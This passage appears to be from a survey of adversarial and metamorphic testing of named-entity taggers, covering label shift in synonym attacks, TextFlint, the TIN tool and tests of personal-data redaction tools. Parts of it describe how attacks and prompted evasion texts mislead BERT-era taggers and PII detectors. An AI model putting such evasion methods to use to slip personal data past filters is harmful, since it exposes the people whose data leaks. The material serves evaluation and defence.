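A true synonym is the safest replacement, since changing "rackets" to "racquets" adds no doubt about Wilson, but automatic methods seldom find one. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined PWWS, an attack on text classifiers that takes its synonyms from WordNet. Of 26,600 replacements in news articles, only 20.2% were synonyms for the word's sense in the article. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". These shares are approximate, because Chiang and Lee used a program to guess each word's sense. Chen and colleagues pick synonyms at random, whereas PWWS looks for damaging ones, but their method runs the same risk with "racket", which WordNet also lists as a word for noise and for a fraudulent scheme.

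Masked language models are even less reliable, because they propose words that fit the gap regardless of meaning. Among BERT's 30 best proposals for a hidden word, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.08 synonyms with the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. Nearly 29 of the 30 had no such relation to the original word in WordNet, though some of these may still be acceptable, since WordNet does not record every near-synonym. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers judged whether replacements preserved meaning. The paper concludes that taking a masked language model's first 48 or 50 proposals doesn't work without a further limit on word similarity. Chen and colleagues mention no such limit for RoBERTa's proposals, so the replacements that lowered F1 the most are also the most likely to have changed the right tag.

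A similarity threshold on word vectors filters out only some bad replacements. It works well against antonyms if the vectors were designed to keep opposites apart, but it is poor at separating synonyms that fit the word's sense in context from synonyms of its other senses. Chiang and Lee measured this with a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and got 0.98 for antonyms but 0.63 for synonyms of the wrong sense.

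Similarity thresholds on whole sentences are weaker because most of the words stay the same. Chiang and Lee replaced up to 10 words per news article with random common words, and the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or above. Many attacks set the threshold at 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Changing "rackets" to "guidance" would probably pass such a threshold in a sentence of ordinary length.

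A perfect measure of meaning would not solve the problem either. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues label one altered sentence "improper" because it has Ronaldo playing "for" Manchester United instead of "against" them, but the change does not affect the correct tags.

Changing one context word can change the right answer even when the two texts are rated as very similar in meaning. *NLP Verification* (2024) gives an example in which the original question asks whether having feelings makes "you" a computer or a human, and the paraphrase asks the same about "it". The new pronoun changes the question from one about the listener to one about computers in general. Two annotators rated the questions as very similar in meaning, but both found that the paraphrase no longer had the original label.

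### Grammar filters and keeping a distance from names

Neither a part-of-speech filter nor a rule against new names would stop the change in the "Wilson" example, because "rackets" and "guidance" are both common nouns. Part-of-speech filters are meant to prevent ungrammatical sentences, but even dedicated grammar checkers are unreliable at detecting them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, the grammar checker LanguageTool found only about one error per text.

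Yang and colleagues insert only one word into a sentence. It is the first or last word of a name already in the sentence, and they place it more than two words from any name. They ignore any changed tags within two words of the insertion. In one example, the tagger no longer recognised "Paul Fischer" after the attack put "Fischer" at the start of the sentence. Yang and colleagues' claim that this design avoids label shift perfectly is too strong, because distant words can also affect a name's type, as in the lists that Dirkson and colleagues found.

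Yang and colleagues' second criterion does not use the correct tags. For example, the attack inserts "South" into a sentence about South Korea, and the tagger marks the inserted word as a place. When the attack then hides "South Korea", the tagger no longer marks "South". Yang and colleagues count this as an error because the inserted word and "South Korea" should be unrelated. But a reader might also take a stray "South" for a place only because South Korea is mentioned nearby. For RoBERTa on English OntoNotes, 52.6% of entities met this criterion, but only 17.1% met the first, which is better evidence of an error.

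Yang and colleagues also ran RockNER and CLARE, counting any change in the tags as a success. They argue that the true success rates of these attacks must be lower because of label shift, but do not measure by how much.

### What human annotators can establish

People can determine whether a tag is still right if they are asked about it. Earlier evaluations often asked other questions. Dirkson and colleagues had their raters judge only grammar. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, and recommends asking whether the change preserves the meaning. That is also the wrong question for a tagger, as the Ronaldo sentence shows.

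The largest evidence on labels comes from sentiment analysis. *TCAB* (2022) describes an evaluation in which five workers labelled each of 5,581 altered texts, after one attack had turned "amateurish" into "enthusiastic" and so reversed the opinion in a text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative. Each person saw five originals and five altered texts in mixed order, and never both versions of the same review. The table gives the share of reviews to which they assigned the original label, for five of the nine attacks:

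| Text | Source of replacements | Original label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | Neighbouring word vectors | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| All nine attacks | Various | 71.9% |

With two possible labels, 55.4% is close to chance. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but did the same with 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

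TextFooler's result is better than the work on synonyms suggests. Chiang and Lee found few true synonyms among neighbouring word vectors, yet the difference between TextFooler's texts and the originals was not statistically significant. Evidently, a replacement can preserve the label without being a synonym. The weak results for masked language models fit the concern about RoBERTa's proposals. However, these percentages cannot be applied directly to NER, because a context attack there leaves the name in place.

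Another approach is to change the right answer on purpose. In *Leveraging Expert Guided Adversarial Augmentation For Improving Generalization in Named Entity Recognition*, Reich, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed "Brazil" to "Brazil University", and replaced the company "Munich Re" with "Munich's largest corporation", where "Munich" is a city. Two graduate students with a background in linguistics selected and corrected 1,000 such sentences. In a trial on 50 examples, they agreed on 78%. BERT's F1 was 90.8 on the ordinary test set and 71.8 on the new one. A tagger that ignores the change fails this test, but most of the changes add a word to the name, so the test only partly measures how well a tagger uses context.

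### Can a reader still recover the type?

A defender of context attacks can argue that changing one word rarely leaves a reader without evidence for the right label, because the name and the rest of the sentence remain. For example, a reader can still tell that "Lisbon" is a city when "works in Lisbon" becomes "sings in Lisbon".

The human study by Agarwal and colleagues gives this reply some support. Annotators who saw only the word were right on 132 of the 200 difficult words, while those who saw only the context were right on 47. So the name is often enough, even where the context misleads.

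Changing the context is most likely to alter the tag when the name alone doesn't determine its type, as with "Wilson". Readers also depend on context for these names. So even if readers could identify the type of nearly every name after an attack, they might fail on many of the names on which the attack succeeded.

Readers sometimes disagree about names in unaltered sentences too. Peng and colleagues gave students difficult examples from CoNLL-2003, and the 14 whose answers passed a quality check were divided on "William Hill", the name of both a businessman and the betting company he founded. Published corrections of the dataset also differ. In a sample of 200 disagreements between the original tags and the latest correction, Peng and colleagues attributed 80% to changed annotation rules, 10.5% to mistakes and 9.5% to ambiguous text. Without unaltered sentences for comparison, an evaluator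 would attribute existing disagreements to the attack.

A direct test of whether these attacks change the right answer would show readers a mix of successful attacks and unaltered sentences, but never both versions of the same sentence. It would mark the name under attack and ask for its boundaries and type under the dataset's rules, with "cannot tell" as an option. Several people would judge each sentence without seeing the tagger's answer. If they chose the original tag about as often as on unaltered text, the attack would have exposed real errors. If most chose the tagger's new tag, the tagger would have been right. If they were divided, the sentence would have no single correct answer, and the tagger's answer should not count as an error.

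About 200 sentences of each kind would usually be enough to detect a fall in agreement with the original tag from 90% to 80%. A second group of readers could see the altered context with the name hidden, which would show whether people can tell the type from the remaining words or only from the name. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues report such a test.

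## Automated testing of NER systems without labelled data

Most of the attacks described so far start from text that people have tagged. Developers who want to test a tagger on customer emails or this week's news rarely have such text. New sentences are easy to collect, but someone then has to mark every name in them according to a particular set of rules. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct.

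Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, gets around the problem by comparing a program's outputs for related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication, which for two inputs is

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program, Rᵢ describes how the inputs are related, and Rₒ describes how the outputs should then be related. Their simplest example is the rule that x² = (−x)². A tester who does not know the square of 12,345 can still run a squaring program on 12,345 and −12,345. If the results differ, at least one is wrong.

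The same reasoning applies to names. "Maria Silva joined Acme in Lisbon" and "Maria Silva left Acme in Lisbon" should have the same tags. If a tagger labels "Acme" as an organisation in one and a person in the other, it has made a mistake, but the comparison doesn't show which label is wrong. If it labels "Acme" as a person in both, the test passes despite the errors. Metamorphic testing still depends on label preservation, because the tester has to be confident that the correct tags are the same in both sentences, even without knowing what they are.

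### TextFlint: automated tests that still need labels

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang et al., 2021) automates the production of test sentences but not the labelling. It contains 80 ways of altering text, 20 for any language task and 60 for particular tasks. These alterations do not depend on the responses of the system under test, so the same altered sentences can be used to test every system. TextFlint derives the new tags from the old ones, so it can score a tagger only on text that people have tagged.

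Gui and colleagues applied five NER alterations to CoNLL-2003. They tested ten taggers published between 2016 and 2019, and ran four of the alterations on commercial services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For the services, they scored only persons, locations and organisations. The table gives F1 before and after each alteration:

| Alteration | What it does | Average of ten taggers | BERT | Average of three services |
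|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConcatSent | Joins several sentences | 91.1 → 89.5 | 91.4 → 89.9 | not tested |
| EntTypos | Misspells names | 91.8 → 82.7 | 92.2 → 85.0 | 72.0 → 65.1 |
| SwapLonger | Writes abbreviations out in full | 91.1 → 65.1 | 91.4 → 79.3 | 70.5 → 54.5 |
| OOV | Inserts names outside the vocabulary | 91.1 → 64.3 | 91.4 → 68.7 | 70.5 → 55.0 |
| CrossCategory | Inserts names from another category | 91.1 → 44.3 | 91.4 → 44.4 | 70.5 → 34.9 |

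BERT coped much better than the average tagger with names written out in full, but only slightly better with unfamiliar ones.

CrossCategory lowered scores the most, but its results are hard to interpret. In one example it changes "I love NLP" to "I love Shanghai", and it is unclear from the description whether the correct tag is then that of the old name or the new one. If the test kept the old tag, it would penalise a tagger for recognising Shanghai as a place. That would explain why all ten taggers scored between 41 and 47, although their scores on OOV ranged from 44 to 73. Gui and colleagues state that BERT lost more than half of its accuracy on NER, but on CoNLL-2003 this is true only for CrossCategory.

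Three native speakers rated 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each alteration. They found nearly all the altered texts about as plausible as the originals. The exception was ConcatSent, whose rating fell from 4.14 to 3.54 out of 5 because the joined sentences were unrelated. The ratings covered plausibility and grammar but not tags, so they do not settle the question about CrossCategory.

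A further problem with borrowed labels is that they may follow different annotation rules from the service being tested. On unaltered text, Google's commercial service scored 59, Amazon's 70 and Microsoft's 83. Gui and colleagues examined 100 badly processed sentences and found that Google's service often marks a name inside a longer name, which the CoNLL-2003 annotators did not do. Part of its low score therefore reflects different rules rather than mistakes. Amazon's service often confused locations with organisations. A metamorphic relation avoids the difference in rules because it compares a service's outputs only with each other.

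### Relations for one company's system, and tests of slot filling

The correct outputs for the two inputs can differ, as long as the tester knows how they should. In *Metamorphic testing of named entity recognition systems* (2022), Xu, Zhou and colleagues used metamorphic testing to find real bugs without an oracle in Litigant, an industrial NER system of the Chinese company Ant Group.

According to *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems* (Yu, Hu et al., 2023), the test used two relations specific to Litigant. One concerns two companies' roles as plaintiff and defendant. The other lengthens a parent company's name to form a subsidiary's name, which Litigant should recognise as a subsidiary. Yu and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because these relations depend on what Litigant was built to do.

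Liu, Feng and Chen's *DialTest* (2021) automatically tests dialogue systems built on recurrent neural networks, an older design than BERT. It detected hundreds of errors in slot filling and intent detection, the task of working out what a user wants. DialTest alters existing requests in ways meant to preserve their known answers, so its starting point is closer to TextFlint's than to a label-free test's.

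DialTest uses Gini impurity to guide its choice of altered requests. For probabilities pᵢ, this is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is higher when the network is less sure. For example, the impurity is 0.18 if the network gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 if it gives each 0.5. The method needs the network's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### How TIN alters a sentence

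Yu and colleagues wanted a test that would work on any NER system. Their tool, TIN, needs only the final labels. It runs the system on an ordinary sentence, takes whatever the system marks as the entities, and makes altered versions in four ways:

| Alteration | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | BERT proposes a new verb or adjective with the same part of speech | "independent" becomes "American" |
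| Phrase replacement | The word-vector model sense2vec proposes a similar noun phrase | "emergency care" becomes "medical care" |
| Statement to question | A grammatical parser finds the main verb, and TIN moves or adds an auxiliary | "He has faced floods" becomes "Has he faced floods?" |
| Entity shuffle | Entities of the same type swap places at random | "Spotify, Apple Music, and Deezer" becomes "Apple Music, Spotify, and Deezer" |

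Each replacement changes one word or phrase outside the entities that the system has marked. The shuffle needs at least two entities of the same type and is safest in lists, where order hardly matters. Elsewhere it can produce nonsense such as "Japan is the capital of Tokyo", though both words remain place names.

Turning a statement into a question can remove a capital letter that helps a tagger recognise a name. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, "Twitter was the obvious solution" becomes "Was twitter the obvious solution", with a small "t". If the tool really makes that change, a tagger may then miss the name because of the lost capital rather than the new word order.

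TIN also inherits the system's mistakes. If the system labels "Acme" as a person, the shuffle may produce "Acme joined Maria Silva in Lisbon". Yu and colleagues argue that this causes no false alarms, because the original label was already wrong and any report about the pair would be justified. That is true by their definition of a correct report, but the report may point to a different error from the one that produced the strange sentence.

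### Two filters and two relations

TIN's semantic filter checks word and phrase replacements. It uses BERT to compute one vector for the original word or phrase in its sentence and another for the replacement in the new sentence, and discards the new sentence if the vectors' cosine similarity is below 0.65. This catches more bad replacements than comparing whole sentences, but two words can have similar vectors and still suggest different entity types for a nearby name.

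The syntactic filter applies to all four alterations. It uses SynEval, a program that estimates how natural a sentence is from how predictable a language model finds it. TIN calculates

ε = SynEval(s) − SynEval(s′)

where s is the original sentence and s′ the altered one, and discards s′ if ε exceeds a threshold. For three of the four systems tested, the threshold was 0, so an altered sentence had to score at least as well as the original. For Flair-CoNLL, which has only four entity types, Yu and colleagues allowed a fall of 0.02 for questions and 0.01 for the other alterations. They chose the thresholds to balance the number and quality of the test sentences, apparently on the same systems they went on to evaluate, so the filters may do less well on a new system.

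After a word or phrase replacement, TIN compares only the entities that occur in both sentences:

N(s, e) = N(s′, e), for every entity e in both s and s′

N(s, e) is the label that the system gives e in s. The restriction is necessary because a replacement can introduce a new name. Questions and shuffles introduce none, so for them TIN requires the full lists of entities and labels to match:

N(s) = N(s′)

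One BBC sentence describes pro-US accounts that had "posed as independent media outlets" and passed off content from outlets "such as BBC News Russian" as their own. The system correctly labelled "BBC News Russian" as an organisation, but changed the label to "miscellaneous" when TIN replaced "independent" with "American". The system also labelled "American", but TIN ignored this because the word wasn't in the original sentence. "US" was labelled as a location both times, so TIN reported the pair only because of the conflict over "BBC News Russian".

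The changed word is about fifteen words before the name and does not affect what kind of entity BBC News Russian is. A developer can see the mistake at once, but TIN found it without being given the correct label. Other replacements do change the correct label, as in the "Wilson" example. A tagger that correctly changed its label would then violate the relation, and TIN would report it.

### The manual check

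Yu and colleagues used TIN to test four NER systems on 3,223 unlabelled sentences from BBC News. Two were Flair taggers, trained on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes respectively, and two were commercial services from Azure and AWS. The systems have between 4 and 18 entity types each and share only three, so a single labelled test set would not have suited them all.

Two people checked a sample of the reports separately and then agreed on a verdict. A report counted as correct if at least one of its two sentences contained an NER error. If the only error was in an altered sentence that was ungrammatical or hard to understand, they counted the report as a false alarm. Precision is the share of reports that were correct:

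| System | Word replacement | Phrase replacement | Question | Shuffle | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-CoNLL | 43 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 33 of 36 | 40 of 50 | 86.6% |
| Flair-OntoNotes | 41 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 85.0% |
| Azure | 45 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 93.0% |
| AWS | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 45 of 48 | 44 of 50 | 93.4% |

In total, 702 of the 784 reports (89.5%) were correct. A sample of 50 allows only rough comparisons. If 45 of 50 reports are correct, the true precision could plausibly be between 78% and 97%.

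Pooled across the four systems, precision is 93.5% for questions, 92% for phrases, 88.5% for words and 84.5% for shuffles. Shuffles may do worse because they can move a name into a context that suggests another type, and because the semantic filter does not apply to them.

The definition of a correct report is generous, because the error doesn't have to involve the entity on which the two outputs disagree. If a long news sentence contains several names, a mistake on any of them would justify the report. Yu and colleagues do not separate such reports from those where the error does involve that entity. This matters little to a developer who reads every report anyway, but it may make the relations look more reliable than they are.

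The checkers also sorted 468 of the errors by type:

| Error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 160 | 34.2% | Azure labelled the Ethiopian city of Mekelle as a person |
| Wrong boundaries | 137 | 29.3% | AWS split "Project Stratum", a broadband scheme, into two entities |
| Spurious entity | 92 | 19.7% | Flair-OntoNotes labelled "halfway" as a number |
| Missed entity | 79 | 16.9% | Flair-CoNLL missed "ESA", in brackets after the association's full name |

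These shares describe only the errors that TIN finds and may not hold for all the errors that the systems make. TIN can detect a missed name only if the system recognises it in one of the two sentences. A rare surname that the system never recognises produces no disagreement, so missed names probably make up more than 16.9% of all the systems' errors.

### The comparison with BERT-Attack and CLARE

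TIN and adversarial attacks both alter sentences to expose errors, but attacks search for changes that make the system fail, while TIN makes its changes regardless of the result. Yu and colleagues compared TIN on the CoNLL-2003 test set with BERT-Attack and CLARE, two attacks that take their new words from a masked language model. Only the attacks need the test set's labels. TIN's precision was 96.1% (171 of 178 reports), compared with 24% for BERT-Attack (12 of 50) and 28% for CLARE (14 of 50).

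It is unclear whether these results come from a BERT tagger trained on CoNLL-2003, as stated in the paper's text, or from Flair-CoNLL, as stated in the caption of the results table. The results of the two attacks differ by only two sentences, which could easily be chance. The gap between them and TIN is much too large to be chance, whichever tagger was used.

This is some of the most direct evidence on how many published attack successes are real errors. About three quarters of the sentences automatically counted as successful attacks failed the manual check. These failures may not all be label shift, because the checkers also rejected errors in unnatural sentences. Both attacks can change many words in a sentence, so much of their output may have been rejected as unnatural. Yu and colleagues do not say how many sentences failed for each reason.

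TIN's test was also easier. An attack normally starts from a sentence that the tagger labels correctly, so the error has to be in the altered version, which must also read naturally. TIN's test counts errors in either the original or the altered sentence.

Yu and colleagues also say that earlier attacks on NER need a model's parameters and are therefore hard to use on commercial services, but the two works they cite do not need them. SeqAttack's searches use confidence scores, and RockNER replaces names with others from a prepared list. TIN's advantage is that it needs neither confidence scores nor labelled text.

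### Errors that the relations cannot reveal

Precision measures only the share of a tool's reports that are correct, so a tool that reported only one error, correctly, would have a precision of 100%. Recall would measure the share of a system's errors that TIN finds, but Yu and colleagues do not report it. They could have estimated it on CoNLL-2003, which has correct labels, by counting how many of the tagger's known errors TIN reported.

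TIN detects inconsistent answers, so it misses any error that the system makes in the same way in both sentences. This is a serious gap if taggers rely heavily on the names themselves. A tagger that has learned to label "Washington" as a place will probably do so whether the president "signed" or "approved" a bill, so changing the verb will not reveal the error.

Cho and colleagues' results give an idea of the size of this gap, though for other tasks. They ran 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using datasets with known answers. In about 27% of the tests, the answer to the original input was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, it was wrong and the relation failed, so the tests flagged only about 10 in every 37 wrong answers. The proportion flagged ranged from about an eighth in question answering to a third in relation extraction, the task of identifying how two entities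 in a text are connected.

The relations also failed in 11% of tests where the original answer was right, which usually means the altered input caused an error. A labelled dataset could not have revealed those errors without altered inputs. Cho and colleagues therefore see metamorphic testing as a complement to labelled tests, most useful where labels are scarce.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of separate mistakes. TIN can make many altered versions of one sentence. If the system mislabels an entity in the original, each version it labels correctly will produce another report of the same mistake. One boundary error can also appear as several suspicious entities. When AWS split "Project Stratum", TIN listed "Project", "Stratum" and "Project Stratum" separately.

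### Repairing the output

TIN also tries to correct the labels on which two outputs disagree. It changes the output for the current sentence without retraining the model, so it works on commercial services whose models the user can't alter, but the same error may recur in the next sentence.

An entity is suspicious if it occurs in both sentences and receives different labels. TIN masks one word of the entity at a time, or one fragment if BERT splits the word, and uses BERT to predict replacements. For "BBC News", the results might include "CNN News", "Fox News" and "BBC Newspaper". TIN drops replacements that have a low probability under BERT, differ too much in meaning, or change the format, for example by losing an initial capital. It then puts each remaining name into the sentence, runs the NER system again and records the label.

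Each result counts as a weighted vote for its label. The weight is

F = c · p · exp(2.5 · sim)

where p is BERT's raw score for the replacement and sim is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the old and new entities. The factor c is normally 1. TIN multiplies it by 0.2 if the system does not recognise the new name as an entity, and by 0.5 if BERT replaced only a fragment of a word. TIN adds up the votes and chooses the label with the highest total.

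Suppose a system can't decide whether "Acme" in "Maria Silva joined Acme in Lisbon" is an organisation or a person, and two replacements pass the filters. "Google" has p = 8 and sim = 0.8, and the system labels it as an organisation. "Rosa" has p = 6 and sim = 0.6, and the system labels it as a person:

- Organisation: 8 × exp(2.5 × 0.8) = 8 × 7.39 = 59.1
- Person: 6 × exp(2.5 × 0.6) = 6 × 4.48 = 26.9

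TIN therefore labels "Acme" as an organisation in both sentences. If the system had failed to recognise "Google" as an entity, the vote for "no entity" would have been only 0.2 × 59.1 = 11.8, and TIN would have chosen "person". The low weight protects real names from deletion but makes spurious ones harder to remove.

If two repaired entities overlap, TIN keeps the one with the higher score. In one example, "Cricket South Africa" scored 0.911 and "South Africa" 0.503, so only the longer name remained.

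The method assumes that similar names have the same type in the same context. This works for "BBC News", which BERT replaces with other broadcasters. In an ambiguous context such as "James won the league", however, BERT might propose both players and teams, and the vote would then depend on which it proposes more often rather than on what "James" refers to. The votes are also the NER system's own predictions, so if it mislabels unfamiliar company names in general, it may mislabel the replacements too.

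Yu and colleagues checked the repairs by hand for 3,828 suspicious entities:

| System | Suspicious entities | Errors fixed | Correct labels spoiled | Net reduction in errors | Correct before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-CoNLL | 690 | 192 of 356 | 14.4% | 40.4% | 48% → 69% |
| Flair-OntoNotes | 1,149 | 264 of 549 | 19.5% | 26.8% | 52% → 65% |
| AWS | 1,017 | 275 of 498 | 12.1% | 42.6% | 51% → 72% |
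| Azure | 972 | 325 of 474 | 17.1% | 50.6% | 51% → 76% |

TIN fixed 1,056 of 1,877 errors, or 56%. It also made 313 of the 1,951 correct labels incorrect. The net reduction is the number of errors fixed minus the number introduced, divided by the original number of errors. For Azure, this is (325 − 85)/474, or 50.6%.

These figures apply only to suspicious entities. About half of their labels were wrong before the repair, mostly because TIN selects entities that a system has labelled in two different ways. At most one of the two labels can be right, and usually one is. We can therefore infer almost nothing from this share about how often the system errs in general, and a net reduction of 50.6% does not mean that Azure's service made half as many errors on BBC news. The repair does not change names that the system mislabels consistently.

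Copying one of the two labels at random to both sentences would also be right about half the time, so the last column shows an improvement over guessing. A stronger comparison would be a majority vote over the labels the entity had already received in TIN's altered sentences, which would need no replacement names or further calls to the system. Yu and colleagues do not test such a rule, so it is unclear how much the scoring formula contributes.

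Using the repair on live text would require testing every sentence first, by running the system on several altered versions and then on several replacement names for each conflict. These extra runs would raise the cost of a commercial service that charges for each request. In systems that remove patients' names, a repair that deletes a correct entity also does more harm than one that changes its type.

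### The evidence from large language models

TIN's results date from 2023 and concern Flair's taggers and commercial services of that time. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks. Their catalogue lists 191 relations, including 17 for NER. It covers those of TIN and Litigant, as well as relations about whole passages. For example, joining two sentences should produce an output with the entities of both, and removing a sentence should remove only its entities. TextFlint's ConcatSent could work without labels if it used such a relation.

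The catalogue also has relations for part-of-speech tagging. A tester can move a clause that begins with "because", or add an irrelevant sentence at the start or end of a text, then check that the tags of the original words stay the same.

Cho and colleagues ran experiments on question answering, sentiment analysis, relation extraction and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), but not on NER. The false-alarm rates they report for NER, 2% to 20%, come from TIN. The upper limit should be 22%, because only 39 of the 50 shuffle reports for Flair-OntoNotes were correct.

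In Cho and colleagues' own experiments, the models violated a relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests. The researchers inspected 967 of these violations and judged 62% to be real faults. This figure is not directly comparable with TIN's 89.5%, because they sampled the same number of violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so rarely violated relations count as much as frequently violated ones.

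Much of the difference may come from the tasks. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the meaning too much or too little, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". This could happen in NER too. Other false alarms arose because the program that judged whether two free-form answers meant the same thing sometimes treated "unknown" and a rewording of it as different. This problem did not occur in natural language inference, which has only three possible answers. A tagger with a fixed set of labels should also avoid most of it, but a language model that does NER by writing out a list of names may not.

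Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, though 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that this instability is not a major concern, but it still matters for a single test, because a label may have changed by chance rather than because of the altered word. Testers who use TIN's relations on a language model should first send it the unaltered sentence several times to see how often the labels change on their own. No published metamorphic test of a large language model on NER was found.

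## Tests of systems that find personal data

Redaction tools find and remove personal data, such as names, addresses and account numbers, before a document is shared. Finding names is NER, so these tools can make the same mistakes as a tagger. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested redaction tools, including several that use large language models, and provide evidence on whether the failures of BERT-era taggers persist.

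Tests of systems that find personal data can measure how well they handle three kinds of difficulty. In deliberate evasion, someone hides personal data from a detector, for example to get customer records past a filter on outgoing email. In artificial perturbation, researchers use a program to alter texts or generate difficult ones. Ordinary variation includes the typing errors, missing punctuation and unusual names found in real documents. A detector that handles ordinary variation may still fail against an evader, who can keep trying until something gets through.

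### How redaction tools work

Most tools combine fixed patterns with an NER model. A US social security number has three digits, then two, then four, usually with hyphens between them, so a pattern can find it whatever the surrounding words are. Names have no fixed form, so the tools use the NER model to find them. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, works this way. By default it uses a tagger from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to find people and places.

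Some newer tools use a large language model, which does NER by writing text instead of choosing a tag for each word. The prompt gives the entity types and a sentence. The model may copy the sentence with brackets around the names, as in "[Maria Silva PERSON] joined [Acme ORGANISATION]", or list the names separately. An ordinary program then reads the answer and works out which characters to delete. Unlike tagging, this method can fail because the model copies the sentence incorrectly or writes an answer that the program cannot read.

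In their January 2026 assessment, Zhan and colleagues found that the answer format strongly affected scores. Averaged over eight trained models, F1 on CoNLL-2003 was 93.6 when the models put brackets around names, but 61.6 when they had to give each name's position by counting characters. With brackets, the best models were about level with older systems on general text, with the best language model scoring 91.3 on OntoNotes and the best older system 92.1. The language models were clearly behind on GENIA, a biomedical dataset in which names can contain other names, at 79.7 against 83.8.

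Redaction tools often prompt a language model that hasn't been trained for the task, which may work less well than a trained one. In the same comparison, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt scored 90.9 on CoNLL-2003 and 82.2 on OntoNotes. But GPT-3 is an old model, and all of these scores come from unaltered text.

### Why one missed name matters

A single missed name can identify a patient, even if the tool's average F1 is high. If a tool deletes "Maria Silva" nine times and misses her name once, the reader still knows who she is. The risk grows with the number of names in a document. If a tool finds 95% of names and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 names remains is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. To leave 99% of such documents free of names, the tool would have to find about 99.96% of names. In practice, misses tend to cluster, because a tool that fails on an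 unusual surname may fail every time it occurs. Fewer documents then contain a missed name than this calculation predicts.

F1 also counts wrong types and spurious entities, which matter less here unless the tool deletes so much that the document becomes useless.

### Simulated evasion

Of the four studies, Singh and Narayanan's *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) comes closest to testing evasion. (PII stands for "personally identifiable information".) They collected examples of 16 types of personal data from several countries and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write short texts around them. They then ran 17,000 of these texts through three detectors: Presidio and two NER models, Piiranha and StarPII. StarPII's developers trained it to find personal data in program code, so these texts differed from its training data.

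Some of the texts were plain, while others had noisy language or an ambiguous context. For the adversarial texts, GPT-4o-mini had instructions to mislead the detectors through small changes to the characters or a deceptive context. Each kind of text came in two versions. One names the type of data, as in "Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011", and the other leaves out "Zip Code". The table gives the share of texts in which a detector found no personal data at all, first with the type named and then without:

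| Text | Piiranha | Presidio | StarPII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22% / 39% | 3% / 12% | 54% / 91% |
| Noisy | 7% / 12% | 1% / 3% | 26% / 56% |
| Ambiguous context | 35% / 56% | 9% / 21% | 71% / 98% |
| Adversarial | 19% / 24% | 4% / 7% | 69% / 81% |

The adversarial texts were not consistently harder than the plain ones. In four of the six comparisons, the detector less often found nothing in the adversarial texts than in the plain ones.

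One reason may be how Singh and Narayanan selected the texts. They kept a text only if a program could still find the original item in it, which excluded about 30% of the texts GPT-4o-mini wrote. A text that changed the item's characters would normally have failed this check. The remaining adversarial texts therefore probably tested systems on misleading contexts more than on disguised data.

The measure is also crude, because a detector passes if it finds anything. GPT-4o-mini added more personal data to the texts, which gave detectors more chances to find something. This may explain why the noisy texts look easier than the plain ones.

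Ambiguous contexts caused the most failures for all three detectors, and each did worse when the text didn't name the type of data. These results resemble those of the context attacks on BERT taggers and share their weakness, since a human reader may not recognise 209011 as a postcode either if nothing in the text shows that it is one.

Singh and Narayanan also report that the detectors gave the wrong type to 67% of the target items. That is a serious error for a system that treats each type differently, but a tool that masks everything it finds would still have hidden these items.

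This study simulates evasion but does not measure what a determined person could do, because no one changed a text after seeing what a detector missed. The 2021 entity attack succeeded on almost every name because it could try up to 50 replacements. There appears to be no published test of current personal-data detectors against someone who adapts in this way.

### Imitations of careless writing

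In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested detectors on imitations of hastily written text. They wrote 56 templates in seven styles, including abbreviations, chat, typing errors, mixed languages and text without punctuation. A program filled each template ten times with invented personal data, which gave 560 messy texts with 2,330 labelled items. The researchers used another 100 texts, all tidy, for comparison. Texts generated from templates are artificial perturbations, although Zafar and Nowaczyk describe the seven styles as natural variation. A detector also tends to repeat an error across the ten texts from one template, so the effective sample is smaller than 560 texts.

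They tested a spaCy tagger, Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that they prompted without examples. The table gives recall on the tidy texts and then on the messy ones:

| Type of data | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 96.7% → 95.1% | 96.7% → 95.1% | 73.3% → 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% → 45.7% | 72.5% → 45.7% | 93.8% → 47.1% |
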